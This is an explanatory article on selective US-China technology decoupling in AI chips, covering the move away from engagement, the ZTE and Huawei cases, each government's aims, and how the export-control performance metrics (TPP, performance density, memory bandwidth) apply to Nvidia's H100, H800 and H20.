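# Selective technology decoupling between the United States and China: AI chips, AI models and the dependencies that result

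## What is selective technology decoupling, and how did it replace engagement?

Selective technology decoupling is a policy of ending technology ties with a rival in chosen fields while leaving other trade in place. Since 2018 the United States has increasingly restricted Chinese access to the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. China kept out many foreign technology companies long before that, and has responded with new restrictions of its own. The two countries still trade in most other goods.

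Artificial intelligence (AI) is at the centre of the dispute because developers train and run AI models on specialised chips that few companies can design and fewer can manufacture. A government with authority over those companies can influence who gets compute, the computing power that models need. For most of the 1990s and 2000s, American officials had little wish to use such authority against China. They followed a policy usually called engagement, which encouraged trade and investment in the belief that ties to the world economy would make China a more cooperative power.

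### Full decoupling, selective decoupling and de-risking

"Decoupling" means that two technology systems are growing apart, without specifying how far. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* uses the word for the growing separation of two ecosystems that had shared internet protocols, hardware manufacturing, software and standards. Full decoupling, the extreme case Bateman (2022) describes in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, would create distinct technological spheres around the United States and China. It would also shrink trade of every other kind, because nearly all commerce involves technology. In Bateman's account, Washington has pursued a substantial but incomplete reduction in the flow of technology in both directions.

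The phrase "selective decoupling" was in use by December 2019, when the analyst Sourabh Gupta applied it to the first Trump administration's plans. These were already broad, and Gupta counted 28 categories of critical infrastructure, 14 of emerging technology and 10 of sensitive personal data that proposed American rules would put wholly or partly off limits. Besides controlling exports, Washington screens Chinese investments, refuses telecoms licences and visas, and bars some imports. Bateman points out that SenseTime and Hytera, two of the Chinese firms under the heaviest American restrictions, faced entirely different measures.

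The Biden administration preferred the term "de-risking". Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, told an audience in Washington that the United States was "for de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling", a phrase borrowed from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In the same speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) promised to protect a few foundational technologies with "a small yard and high fence". The yard is the set of controlled technologies, and the fence is the strictness of the rules around them.

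De-risking emphasizes reducing risk, which a company can do without ending any tie to China, for example by adding a second supplier elsewhere. Decoupling emphasizes ending ties, as a ban on selling a chip to China does. Sullivan nevertheless counted the chip bans as part of de-risking, so in practice one measure can carry either label. Some critics thought de-risking was too mild a policy. In a set of responses that Brookings published, Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass called it insufficient and decoupling essential.

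Other critics complain that the "small yard" of restricted technologies has grown. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, argues that officials brought whole supply chains under restriction by declaring computing, biotechnology and green technology matters of national security. Triolo adds that the 2022 rules classified chips as "advanced" even though the industry had already moved on to a newer generation.

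The charge about declared aims is only partly fair. It refers to a September 2022 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), in which Sullivan named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the most important fields. But he named them before turning to a programme of domestic investment, and his examples when he discussed export controls were logic and memory chips.

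The main American blacklist grew from 130 Chinese entries in January 2018 to 532 in March 2022, according to Bateman's count, which includes some aliases and subsidiaries. The Wire China (2025) reported that a single rule extended the list to more than 20,000 further companies in the autumn of 2025, though Washington soon suspended the rule.

Sullivan was still insisting in October 2024 that the yard was small, according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, updated on 2 December 2026, partly supports him. It lists a good deal of the chip industry that remains open to China: equipment for older kinds of chip, some design software, open-source chip architectures, materials, and the training of Chinese staff. The controls now cover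 many more firms and more stages of production than in 2018, but they still leave out much of the semiconductor trade.

### Who makes an AI chip

No single country makes an AI chip from start to finish. A design company draws up the circuits with specialised software and sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs, using lithography machines to print each pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer detail than older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A memory maker supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sends data to the processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit.

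The table gives examples of the firms involved. It draws on the Congressional Research Service and on *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the 2022 controls by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

| Stage | Firms outside China | Chinese firms in the same business |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD (United States) | Huawei's HiSilicon, Cambricon |
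| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys (United States) | |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | CXMT |

The United States manufactured only about 10 per cent of the world's semiconductors, according to a figure Sullivan gave in 2023. Its power over the trade comes from the stages before manufacture. CSIS judged in 2022 that every advanced chip factory in the world depended critically on American technology, and that after buying a machine, a factory still needed the supplier's engineers to advise, troubleshoot and repair. Such products are chokepoints because so few firms supply them that whoever controls those firms can deny the products to others.

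A chokepoint matters because buyers depend on the supplier that controls it. A buyer is dependent if it could not quickly or cheaply replace a supplier that stopped deliveries. Dependence can be judged by how concentrated the supply is, whether adequate substitutes exist, and how long a replacement would take. These tests are more useful than the volume of trade, since a country may import large quantities of something it could easily buy elsewhere.

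China's position in AI chips in 2022 shows how the tests work. Supply was highly concentrated, with Nvidia making 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China by an estimate that CSIS cites. Substitutes were poor, partly because programmers had built their work on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and customers who left Nvidia had to solve again many hard problems that CUDA had already solved. CSIS thought some Chinese chip designers were not far behind in time. The longer delay, which chip sales alone would not have shown, was in chipmaking equipment. Without American components, a Chinese equipment industry would have had to reproduce some seven decades of accumulated work. The same tests apply to American reliance on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which Triolo expects to take years to replace.

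### How an American export control works

An export control is a rule that requires government permission before a listed item may be sent to a given country or buyer, or for a given use. The State Department licenses arms. The Commerce Department licenses most dual-use goods, meaning products, software and know-how with both civilian and military applications (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). AI chips are dual-use goods, so Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses them. The bureau's authority comes from a 2018 act that has no expiry date. The previous statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the system running until the new act passed.

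The basic instrument is the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes an item and gives one or more reasons for controlling it, such as missile proliferation or regional stability. Those reasons determine which destinations exporters need permission to ship to. Bateman notes that few of them apply to Canada and many apply to China.

An exporter whose product and destination match an entry must apply for a licence, and the outcome depends on the standard BIS uses to review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", the bureau will normally refuse; CSIS described the 2022 chip rules as a licence requirement in law and a ban in practice. Under "case-by-case review", it may well approve the sale. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still needed a licence, but by May BIS had reportedly approved sales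 to ten Chinese firms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that Washington considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them controlled American items. For many listed organisations, this covers almost anything of American origin, including goods that any other Chinese customer could buy freely. A listed firm can get around the restrictions by trading under another name or through a company it owns. In September 2025, BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, the measure behind the figure of 20,000 companies, which covers any business at least half owned by listed firms. Washington then suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with Beijing. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

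American rules also apply to foreign-made goods with American content, because much of the industry is outside the United States and controls on American exports alone would be of limited use. Bateman gives the example of a Japanese computer worth $1,000. If it contains more than $250 of controlled American parts, its maker generally needs an American licence to sell it to a listed Chinese firm.

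The foreign direct product rule goes further because it can apply to items that contain no American parts. BIS claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also claims jurisdiction if the plant that made them, or a major component of that plant, is such a product.

Sensors and automotive software that two Bosch subsidiaries produced in Germany required an American licence because the equipment used to make them derived from American technology and the company knew that Huawei or its affiliates were the end users. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of enforcement, BIS fined Bosch about $36 million in June 2026 and found that its small compliance team had lacked the expertise to deal with the licensing rule when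 it appeared in 2020.

### From engagement to the controls of October 2022

Controls on technology for China are older than engagement. The United States and its European allies set up a committee in 1949 to coordinate their embargoes on the Soviet bloc, and a separate one for China in 1952. The controls were later loosened, and by the 1990s, Bateman writes, most officials in Washington saw China's rise as broadly compatible with American interests and thought more integration was the remedy for disputes over human rights or market access. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American companies gained customers, suppliers and skilled workers, and the chip industry benefited for a long time. According to the Congressional Research Service, direct American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021.

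By then Beijing had been limiting its exposure to foreign technology for decades. CSIS's *Beyond Decoupling* traces the practice to the 1990s, when China began to separate its domestic internet from the global one. The Great Firewall, a system of blocking and censorship, controls what Chinese users can read. It also left the home market to Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent instead of Google and Meta.

China often set terms for the foreign companies it let in. From 1994 foreign carmakers had to form joint ventures with Chinese partners, which came with pressure to hand over technology. In 2014 Beijing adopted a national plan to build a world-leading chip industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. Made in China 2025, a broader industrial programme, set similar goals for clean energy and aerospace.

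*Beyond Decoupling* concludes that Chinese planning is actively driving the separation. Bateman, writing a year or so earlier, calls Washington the principal driver and Beijing comparatively cautious. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because they concern different periods. China began building barriers first and added to them slowly, while the sharp acceleration of recent years came mostly from the United States.

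American opinion turned against engagement during Barack Obama's second term. Bateman lists the causes: China's military build-up and its fortification of disputed islands, the theft of intellectual property, the repression of the Uyghurs, and pressure on Hong Kong and Taiwan. Speaking for the Biden administration in 2023, Sullivan said that economic policy had rested on the premise that integration would make countries more responsible and open, and that "it didn't turn out that way". He was defending a new policy at the time, and he acknowledged that the premise had held in some cases. But few in either party still argued for it.

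The case of ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, first showed what a cut-off could do. It began as sanctions enforcement rather than technology policy. In 2017 ZTE agreed to pay $1.19 billion for conspiring to evade the American embargo on Iran, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order*. In April 2018 the bureau decided ZTE had broken the settlement and barred American firms from supplying it. The ban covered even common off-the-shelf parts and threatened to put ZTE out of business, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018).

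The Commerce Department (2018) lifted the order in July, within three months of imposing it, after ZTE paid a further $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said in an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). Policymakers had learned that a large Chinese company's survival could depend on ordinary American components. Beijing could draw the same conclusion, which gave China another reason to pursue the self-reliance it already wanted.

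Huawei, a larger company with its own chip designers, was a harder target. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2019, which cut off American suppliers but left Huawei free to have its chips made in foreign factories. In 2020, BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule for Huawei and its affiliates so that any manufacturer using American technology, software or equipment to make chips for them needed permission. According to CSIS, Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, dropped out of the market for several years.

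The restrictions were never total. Both the Trump and Biden administrations licensed billions of dollars in sales of less sensitive goods to Huawei. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese consortium, and because BIS did not list the new owner's company, Honor could resume dealing with American suppliers. The Huawei case showed that control over tools could stop production in another country, but that rules aimed at a named firm had trouble keeping up when the firm restructured.

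An earlier failure supported the same conclusion. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but CSIS reports that the university bought the banned chips through shell companies and used them to build new world-class supercomputers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to make the best commercial technology available to the armed forces, made it even harder to supply civilian buyers while refusing the military.

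On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a licence, with a presumption of denial, for chips above a set level of performance going to anyone in China, including an American company with a data centre there. Banning only finished chips would have sent Nvidia's Chinese customers to its Chinese rivals, so the administration also restricted the software for designing chips, the machines for making them, and the components from which China might build its own machines. The foreign direct product rule extended the controls abroad. This worked because every high-end chip in the world had some connection to the United States, as the legal commentary *United States Announces Export Controls* observes.

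The change of aim mattered as much as the change of scope. The United States had long settled for keeping China a couple of generations behind, but three weeks before the rules appeared, Sullivan said that it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such chips. CSIS described the controls as an attempt to strangle large parts of China's technology industry, but said they were "not a policy of decoupling (yet)".

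The rules also had limited effect without other countries' cooperation, because ASML and Tokyo Electron could sell China machines that American companies no longer could. American officials therefore had to negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments. Both tightened their export licensing in 2023 but still decided for themselves which sales to approve.

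## What do Washington and Beijing each want from it?

The October 2022 controls served several purposes. Bateman counts nine reasons behind recent American restrictions on Chinese technology, from keeping a military edge to influencing opinion at home, and complains that Washington has struggled to rank them. Many are vague and have no obvious stopping point. Some also conflict. For example, barring Chinese graduate students makes it harder for China to acquire technology from American laboratories, but it also deprives those laboratories of skilled researchers.

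Washington's most important aims for AI are to deny advanced AI to the Chinese military, keep a lead in the technology, reduce America's exposure, gain bargaining power and protect industry. Each aim has a different measure of success, so the same chip sale can count as a success for one and a failure for another.

### The American aims

Of Washington's goals, keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military has the widest support. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, said she had not come across any American of either party who would let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said anyone looking for bipartisanship had found it, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

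The success of US controls would show in the weapons and intelligence systems that China can field. Export figures are a poor substitute measure, because a small number of smuggled chips might be enough for a military project. Observers also disagree about how much is at stake. Bateman argued in 2022 that AI's military importance might be overestimated, or at least that AI-driven warfare was a long way off. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote in the foreword to Bateman's study that he would bet the other way.

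Staying ahead in AI is a broader aim and harder to test. Sullivan justified seeking "as large of a lead as possible" because advanced logic and memory chips were foundational, and he counted computing among the "force multipliers" for other technologies. Officials could check whether they had met the older goal of staying a couple of generations ahead, but almost any lead could be larger, so they cannot check whether they have met the new one.

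The present administration has set a less ambitious goal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased the policy on H200-class chips in January 2026, cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American customers. They could ship China no more than half as many units of a chip as they shipped to customers in the United States.

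BIS said the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply. By that standard the United States succeeds as long as it is ahead, which is closer to the policy Sullivan abandoned than to the one he announced. Bateman points out that maximising American technology leadership and minimising China's are different goals. Which of them Washington prefers is unclear under either policy.

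Reducing America's exposure depends more on what Americans buy than on what they sell. Sullivan presented the CHIPS Act, which put $52 billion into semiconductor manufacturing and research, as a way to reduce "overreliance on foreign-produced chips". The act would succeed if the country could quickly replace a lost foreign supplier. Exposure can also mean Chinese influence over systems that Americans use every day. Since 2019 Washington has barred telecoms companies from spending federal subsidies on Huawei or ZTE equipment, partly because officials feared sabotage in a crisis. That year it also forced a Chinese company to sell the dating app Grindr, whose users' personal data could have helped Chinese intelligence choose targets. Refusing to sell chips to China does not directly serve this aim, and could set it back if Beijing responded by withholding goods that Americans need.

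Governments also use restrictions to bargain and to put pressure on adversaries. Trump described the measures against ZTE and Huawei as leverage in wider trade talks, and Bateman writes that Trump used that leverage to win concessions on agriculture and financial services in the "Phase One" trade deal. Sullivan said that allied controls had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment, and concluded that such controls could harm adversaries as well as prevent them from acquiring technology.

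A restriction used as a bargaining tool succeeds if it wins a concession worth more than the restriction itself. This works only if Washington is willing to lift the restriction, and officials who call a control essential to national security cannot easily offer to trade it away. They sometimes do, as when Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce.

Protecting industry means defending American firms from unfair competition and helping them lead in fields Washington considers strategic. The first Trump administration justified its tariffs partly as a response to intellectual property theft. It also made the controls on Huawei especially strict for semiconductors and anything used in 5G devices. American firms' market share and research spending would be reasonable measures of success, and export controls can reduce both. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned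 that broad limits on sales of commercial chip technology to China put American leadership in semiconductors at risk.

### Bateman's three camps

How much trade to give up for these aims depends on whether one thinks technology ties help China more than they help the United States. Bateman sorts participants in the American debate by their answer into restrictionists, cooperationists and centrists, but admits that this grossly oversimplifies.

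Restrictionists see the relationship as zero-sum and believe China is winning. They think Beijing gains lasting strategic advantages from American technology, while Americans get small and temporary benefits such as cheaper goods. Bateman places Matt Pottinger, a deputity national security adviser in the first Trump administration, in this camp, along with Senator Tom Cotton, who proposed a "research blockade" and sweeping controls on high-end chips. Many military and intelligence officials lean towards this view, as do some human rights groups. Human Rights Watch and Freedom House were among 24 organisations that called for escalating action against companies contributing to Chinese mass surveillance.

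Cooperationists think both countries gain from open exchange, and that the United States, with its record of innovation, gains a great deal. They also doubt that governments can predict technological change well enough to control it. Much of the business world shares this view. Google, for example, warned that putting Huawei on the Entity List could create cybersecurity weaknesses. Some progressives hold a similar position for different reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the push for confrontation fed militarism and bigotry, and more than forty activist groups wanted to combine American clean technology with Chinese industrial capacity.

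Centrists accept some decoupling but want it narrow and coordinated with allies. Several, including Senator Chris Coons, have adopted the slogan "small yard, high fence", which Bateman traces to former defence secretary Robert Gates. Centrists emphasise more than the other camps that China's future and the effects of new technologies are uncertain, and they see this as a reason to keep options open.

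Bateman, a centrist, would give priority to "offence", or investment in American research, skills and supply chains. Such investment is slow to produce results but useful whether or not the two economies separate. He would use restrictions, which he calls "defence", to give those investments time to work, and only where China seemed close to an advantage that was unique, strategically significant and long-lasting.

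Bateman (2022), in *Key Takeaways from "U.S.-China Technological 'Decoupling'"*, writes that cooperationists had lost much of their influence during the Obama years, leaving the main argument to restrictionists and centrists. He thought Washington already had plenty of restrictions and should adjust them rather than dramatically increase them. Between 2018 and 2021, filings by Chinese buyers with the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies had fallen 71 per cent, while filings by other foreigners held steady. The Biden administration introduced the October 2022 controls six months after he published this advice.

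The camps fit today's argument over chip sales less well. Warren, a progressive, wants to stop the sales. The best-known defender of the sales, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, talks about winning a global competition rather than about mutual benefit. Both sides now say they want American dominance, but they disagree about whether selling to China supports or undermines it.

### Weaponised interdependence

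Bateman feared that too many restrictions would push China and others to cut ties first, on their own terms. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had already offered a theory of why this might happen. *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) challenges an older liberal view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that economic ties discourage coercion by making countries vulnerable to one another.

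Farrell and Newman argue that as economic networks grow, most business comes to pass through a few hubs. Newcomers tend to connect to members that already have many connections, some services become more valuable as more people use them, and well-connected firms learn faster than others. Companies build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with authority over them can use them against other countries. Many of the hubs are in the United States.

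A government can exploit a hub by closing it to an adversary, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Or it can leave the hub open and watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could observe everyone. The National Security Agency did this when American telecoms companies helped it collect foreign communications. Farrell and Newman also give an older example. Because Britain was at the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, its military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how they might interrupt them.

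A government can exploit a hub on its territory only if it has laws and agencies that can compel the companies involved. Farrell and Newman found that through SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, the United States and its allies could both gather information and cut others off. On the internet, Washington could gather information but had no institutions that could make American online companies exclude other countries. The theory is less useful where trade has no hub, as with oil, which comes from too many sellers for any one government to control supply at a single point.

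AI chips meet these conditions unusually well. A few firms dominate several stages of production, and the foreign direct product rule gives BIS a legal basis to control exports of much of what they make. Licensing can also have something like the panopticon effect. Under the January 2026 policy, companies applying to sell chips to China had to list remote users in China and several other countries, so Washington would learn something about who was using the chips.

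Farrell and Newman expect coercion to push its targets away from the network. A country that has lost access to a hub, or fears it will, may withdraw from the network, build another, or look for hubs of its own to use in retaliation. It stays only while leaving would do it more harm than staying, and each new threat makes staying look riskier. After Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT in 2014, Vladimir Putin said that more and more countries were setting up alternative payment systems. Farrell and Newman also cite the ZTE ban of 2018, which appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

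The ZTE example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance in chips. Farrell and Newman tested their theory on finance and the internet, not chips, and they decline to predict exactly what a target will do. A country may want to leave a network many years before it can. Farrell and Newman think change would come faster if American allies left, because those allies control important hubs or could build alternatives. In the chip trade, those allies would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies make much of what Washington is trying to restrict.

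### What Beijing wants

Chinese leaders had planned to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers well before the October 2022 controls. In April 2020, Xi told a Communist Party economic commission that the pandemic had exposed hidden risks in China's supply chains (Xi, 2020, *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*). He wanted chains that were "independently controllable", with at least one alternative source for every important product. He also wanted China to be able to supply itself at critical moments in fields that affected national security, so that the economy would keep running "in extreme situations".

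That goal is demanding, but it does not require China to stop importing. China could keep buying a foreign chip for years and still meet Xi's test, provided it had a domestic substitute ready when the supply stopped. The policy's success depends on how well Chinese industry would cope with a sudden cut-off, so Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic chip market in ordinary times is only a rough guide to whether it is working.

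Xi also wanted to make international production chains more dependent on China. He said China should strengthen its position along the whole production chain in high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment. He also called for it to develop "assassin's mace" technologies, a Chinese expression for a decisive hidden weapon.

In the Chinese original, Xi describes the purpose of that dependence as being able to retaliate against foreigners who deliberately cut off China's supplies, and so to deter them. The English version published by CSIS is less defensive, and calls for deterrence "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners". The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because China can threaten to retaliate only if it has goods to withhold. Its restrictions on rare-earth exports have since shown that it has such goods.

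In the same speech, Xi condemned the "politicization and weaponization" of supply chains and called for international rules against it. An American official might call this hypocrisy. Xi could reply that China was preparing to respond to a weapon Washington had already used on ZTE and Huawei. Both views fit Farrell and Newman's theory, which suggests that a threatened country will look for chokepoints of its own.

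Beijing has presented self-reliance as compatible with openness to other countries. In *Xi Jinping Speech at the Symposium of Experts* (2020), delivered in August, Xi asked economists and sociologists for ideas for the 14th Five-Year Plan. He stressed the importance of depending less on foreign markets, but promised that China would stay open and cooperate with American companies and state governments. In *Xi Jinping Speech at the Symposium of Scientists* (2020), delivered in September, he urged more investment in basic science and continued recruitment of scientists from abroad.

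China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 described self-reliance in science and technology as strategic support for national development. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 plan went further, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields including chips, machine tools and basic software.

Beijing's aims therefore resemble Washington's. Each government wants to rely less on the other country while keeping that country reliant on its own. Both could partly succeed because the two countries are strong in different goods, but each would then be able to hurt the other.

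### Should Washington deny China chips or keep it reliant on them?

The American aims conflict most directly over the sale of AI chips. A complete ban would do the most to limit the computing power available to the Chinese military and Chinese AI companies. Selling some chips might better preserve American firms' revenue and China's reliance on American technology, and Washington could later use that reliance as leverage.

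Nvidia has the most obvious commercial interest in selling. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate committee that the United States was best served when the world's AI infrastructure was "built on American technology". He added that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He did not explicitly ask to sell to China, but his principles would allow sales of older chips in smaller numbers. Some officials have been more direct. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology.

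Farrell and Newman's account of networks helps explain why this could work. Replacing an established hub means persuading many users to leave it at about the same time. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's CUDA have little reason to move to a Chinese alternative that few others use. A ban removes that obstacle by forcing them to move together. It also gives Chinese chip designers customers and income that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. This helps them improve their platform, which might later attract users in other countries.

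The case for denying China AI chips is that it can use them immediately, whereas any US leverage from its reliance on them would come later, if at all. If Washington stopped sales later, the chips it had already sold would keep running. Under China's military-civil fusion policy, a sale to a civilian company may also help the armed forces.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, takes this position, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Scott told the Senate hearing that if advanced chips were reaching China, the door "must be slammed shut". Among think-tank scholars, Derek Scissors and Hal Brands of the American Enterprise Institute had argued for a similar approach by 2022. Scissors wanted much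 tougher export controls, and Brands proposed working with allies to slow Chinese innovation by denying China technology.

Xi's 2020 speech supports one of the better arguments for withholding chips from China. He wanted domestic substitutes in sensitive fields even when most Chinese companies could still buy American chips freely, so renewed sales are unlikely to persuade Beijing to stop pursuing them. Sales could still slow that effort, because many Chinese companies would presumably choose a better foreign chip if both governments let them. How much they would slow it depends on whether Beijing allows companies to choose, which Washington cannot control.

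Selling also requires some confidence about where the chips go, and that confidence has weakened. Huang used to say with certainty that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China was not using American chips to train its weapons. He offered no such assurance before a House committee on 1 December 2026, and spent much of nearly 12 hours saying that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone. His answers make it harder to rely on Nvidia's word that the Chinese military does not have its chips, though they do not prove that it does.

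The administration has tried to satisfy both sides. In November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres in other countries. In the announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. These goals are compatible as long as the customers are not Chinese. For China, officials still have to decide which chips are good enough to keep its developers interested but not good enough to threaten the American lead, and the answer changes with every new generation of chips.

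Even if sales did keep China reliant, Washington could use that reliance only by threatening to stop selling. Advocates of selling therefore need Chinese companies to believe that supplies will continue, while officials who value leverage need Beijing to believe that they might stop. After the US restrictions on ZTE and Huawei and the October 2022 export controls, Chinese buyers have more reason to believe that supplies might stop than that they will continue.

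## How do the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment work?

To enforce the performance limit in the October 2022 rules, BIS had to define performance so that exporters could calculate it from a data sheet. It has revised the definition several times since, usually after companies found a way to supply computing power that the earlier version didn't cover.

### Total processing performance and performance density

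BIS's basic measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and AI developers often accept less precision to gain speed. Counting operations alone would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16. Multiplying by the bit length usually cancels out this difference, and when it doesn't, BIS uses the highest result.

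For example, the data sheet for Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, gives a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but this assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros in a model. BIS counts operations without that shortcut, which halves the figure to 989.5 trillion.

H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast and the answer is the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832).

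The TPP limit in October 2022 was 4,800, slightly below the 4,992 of Nvidia's previous data-centre chip, the A100. But BIS restricted a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that pass results to one another, so a slow connection leaves chips idle. Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, by cutting the connection speed to 400 GB/s and leaving most of the processor unchanged. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the limit, and Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

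BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023. The new rules also covered more types of chipmaking equipment and added measures against circumvention, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2023). One of these measures extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' operations in other countries, so a firm in Beijing could not avoid it by having chips delivered to a foreign subsidiary.

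BIS replaced connection speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Suppose Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit, but a customer could buy four and do roughly the work of the original. A density limit would still cover the smaller chips, because each would have the same density as the full H100, which is 19.4 with 814 square millimetres of silicon.

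The October 2023 rules combined the two measures in two bands. These are the limits for chips designed or marketed for data centres:

| Band | Chips covered | What a sale to China required |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which could then insist on a licence |

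Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside both bands. It has as much silicon as the H100, but Nvidia disabled so much of its computing capability that it performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368 TPP

2,368 ÷ 814 = a density of 2.9

Because the H20's TPP was below 2,400, it would have entered the lower band only with a density of at least 3.2. If it had been 1.4 per cent faster, its TPP would have passed 2,400, where the density limit drops to 1.6, and the rules would have covered it. Nvidia very likely designed the chip to stay below these limits.

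A chip just under the 4,800 limit would have needed about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon to stay below a density of 1.6. That is about 3.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so in practice a chip made from a single piece of silicon was limited to 2,400. Nvidia could restore the fast connection it had removed from the H800, because BIS had dropped connection speed from its criteria. The H20 exchanges data with other chips at 900 GB/s.

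### Memory, the H20 and the H200

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, but a chip running a model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read this data.

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s and can read the whole model about 57 times a second, so a single user can receive at most about 57 tokens a second. The H100 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, but its bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s limits it to about 48. The H20's advantage shrinks when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. Calculation speed then matters more, as it does in training.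 The October 2023 limits had therefore left China with a chip that was good for running models but poor for training them.

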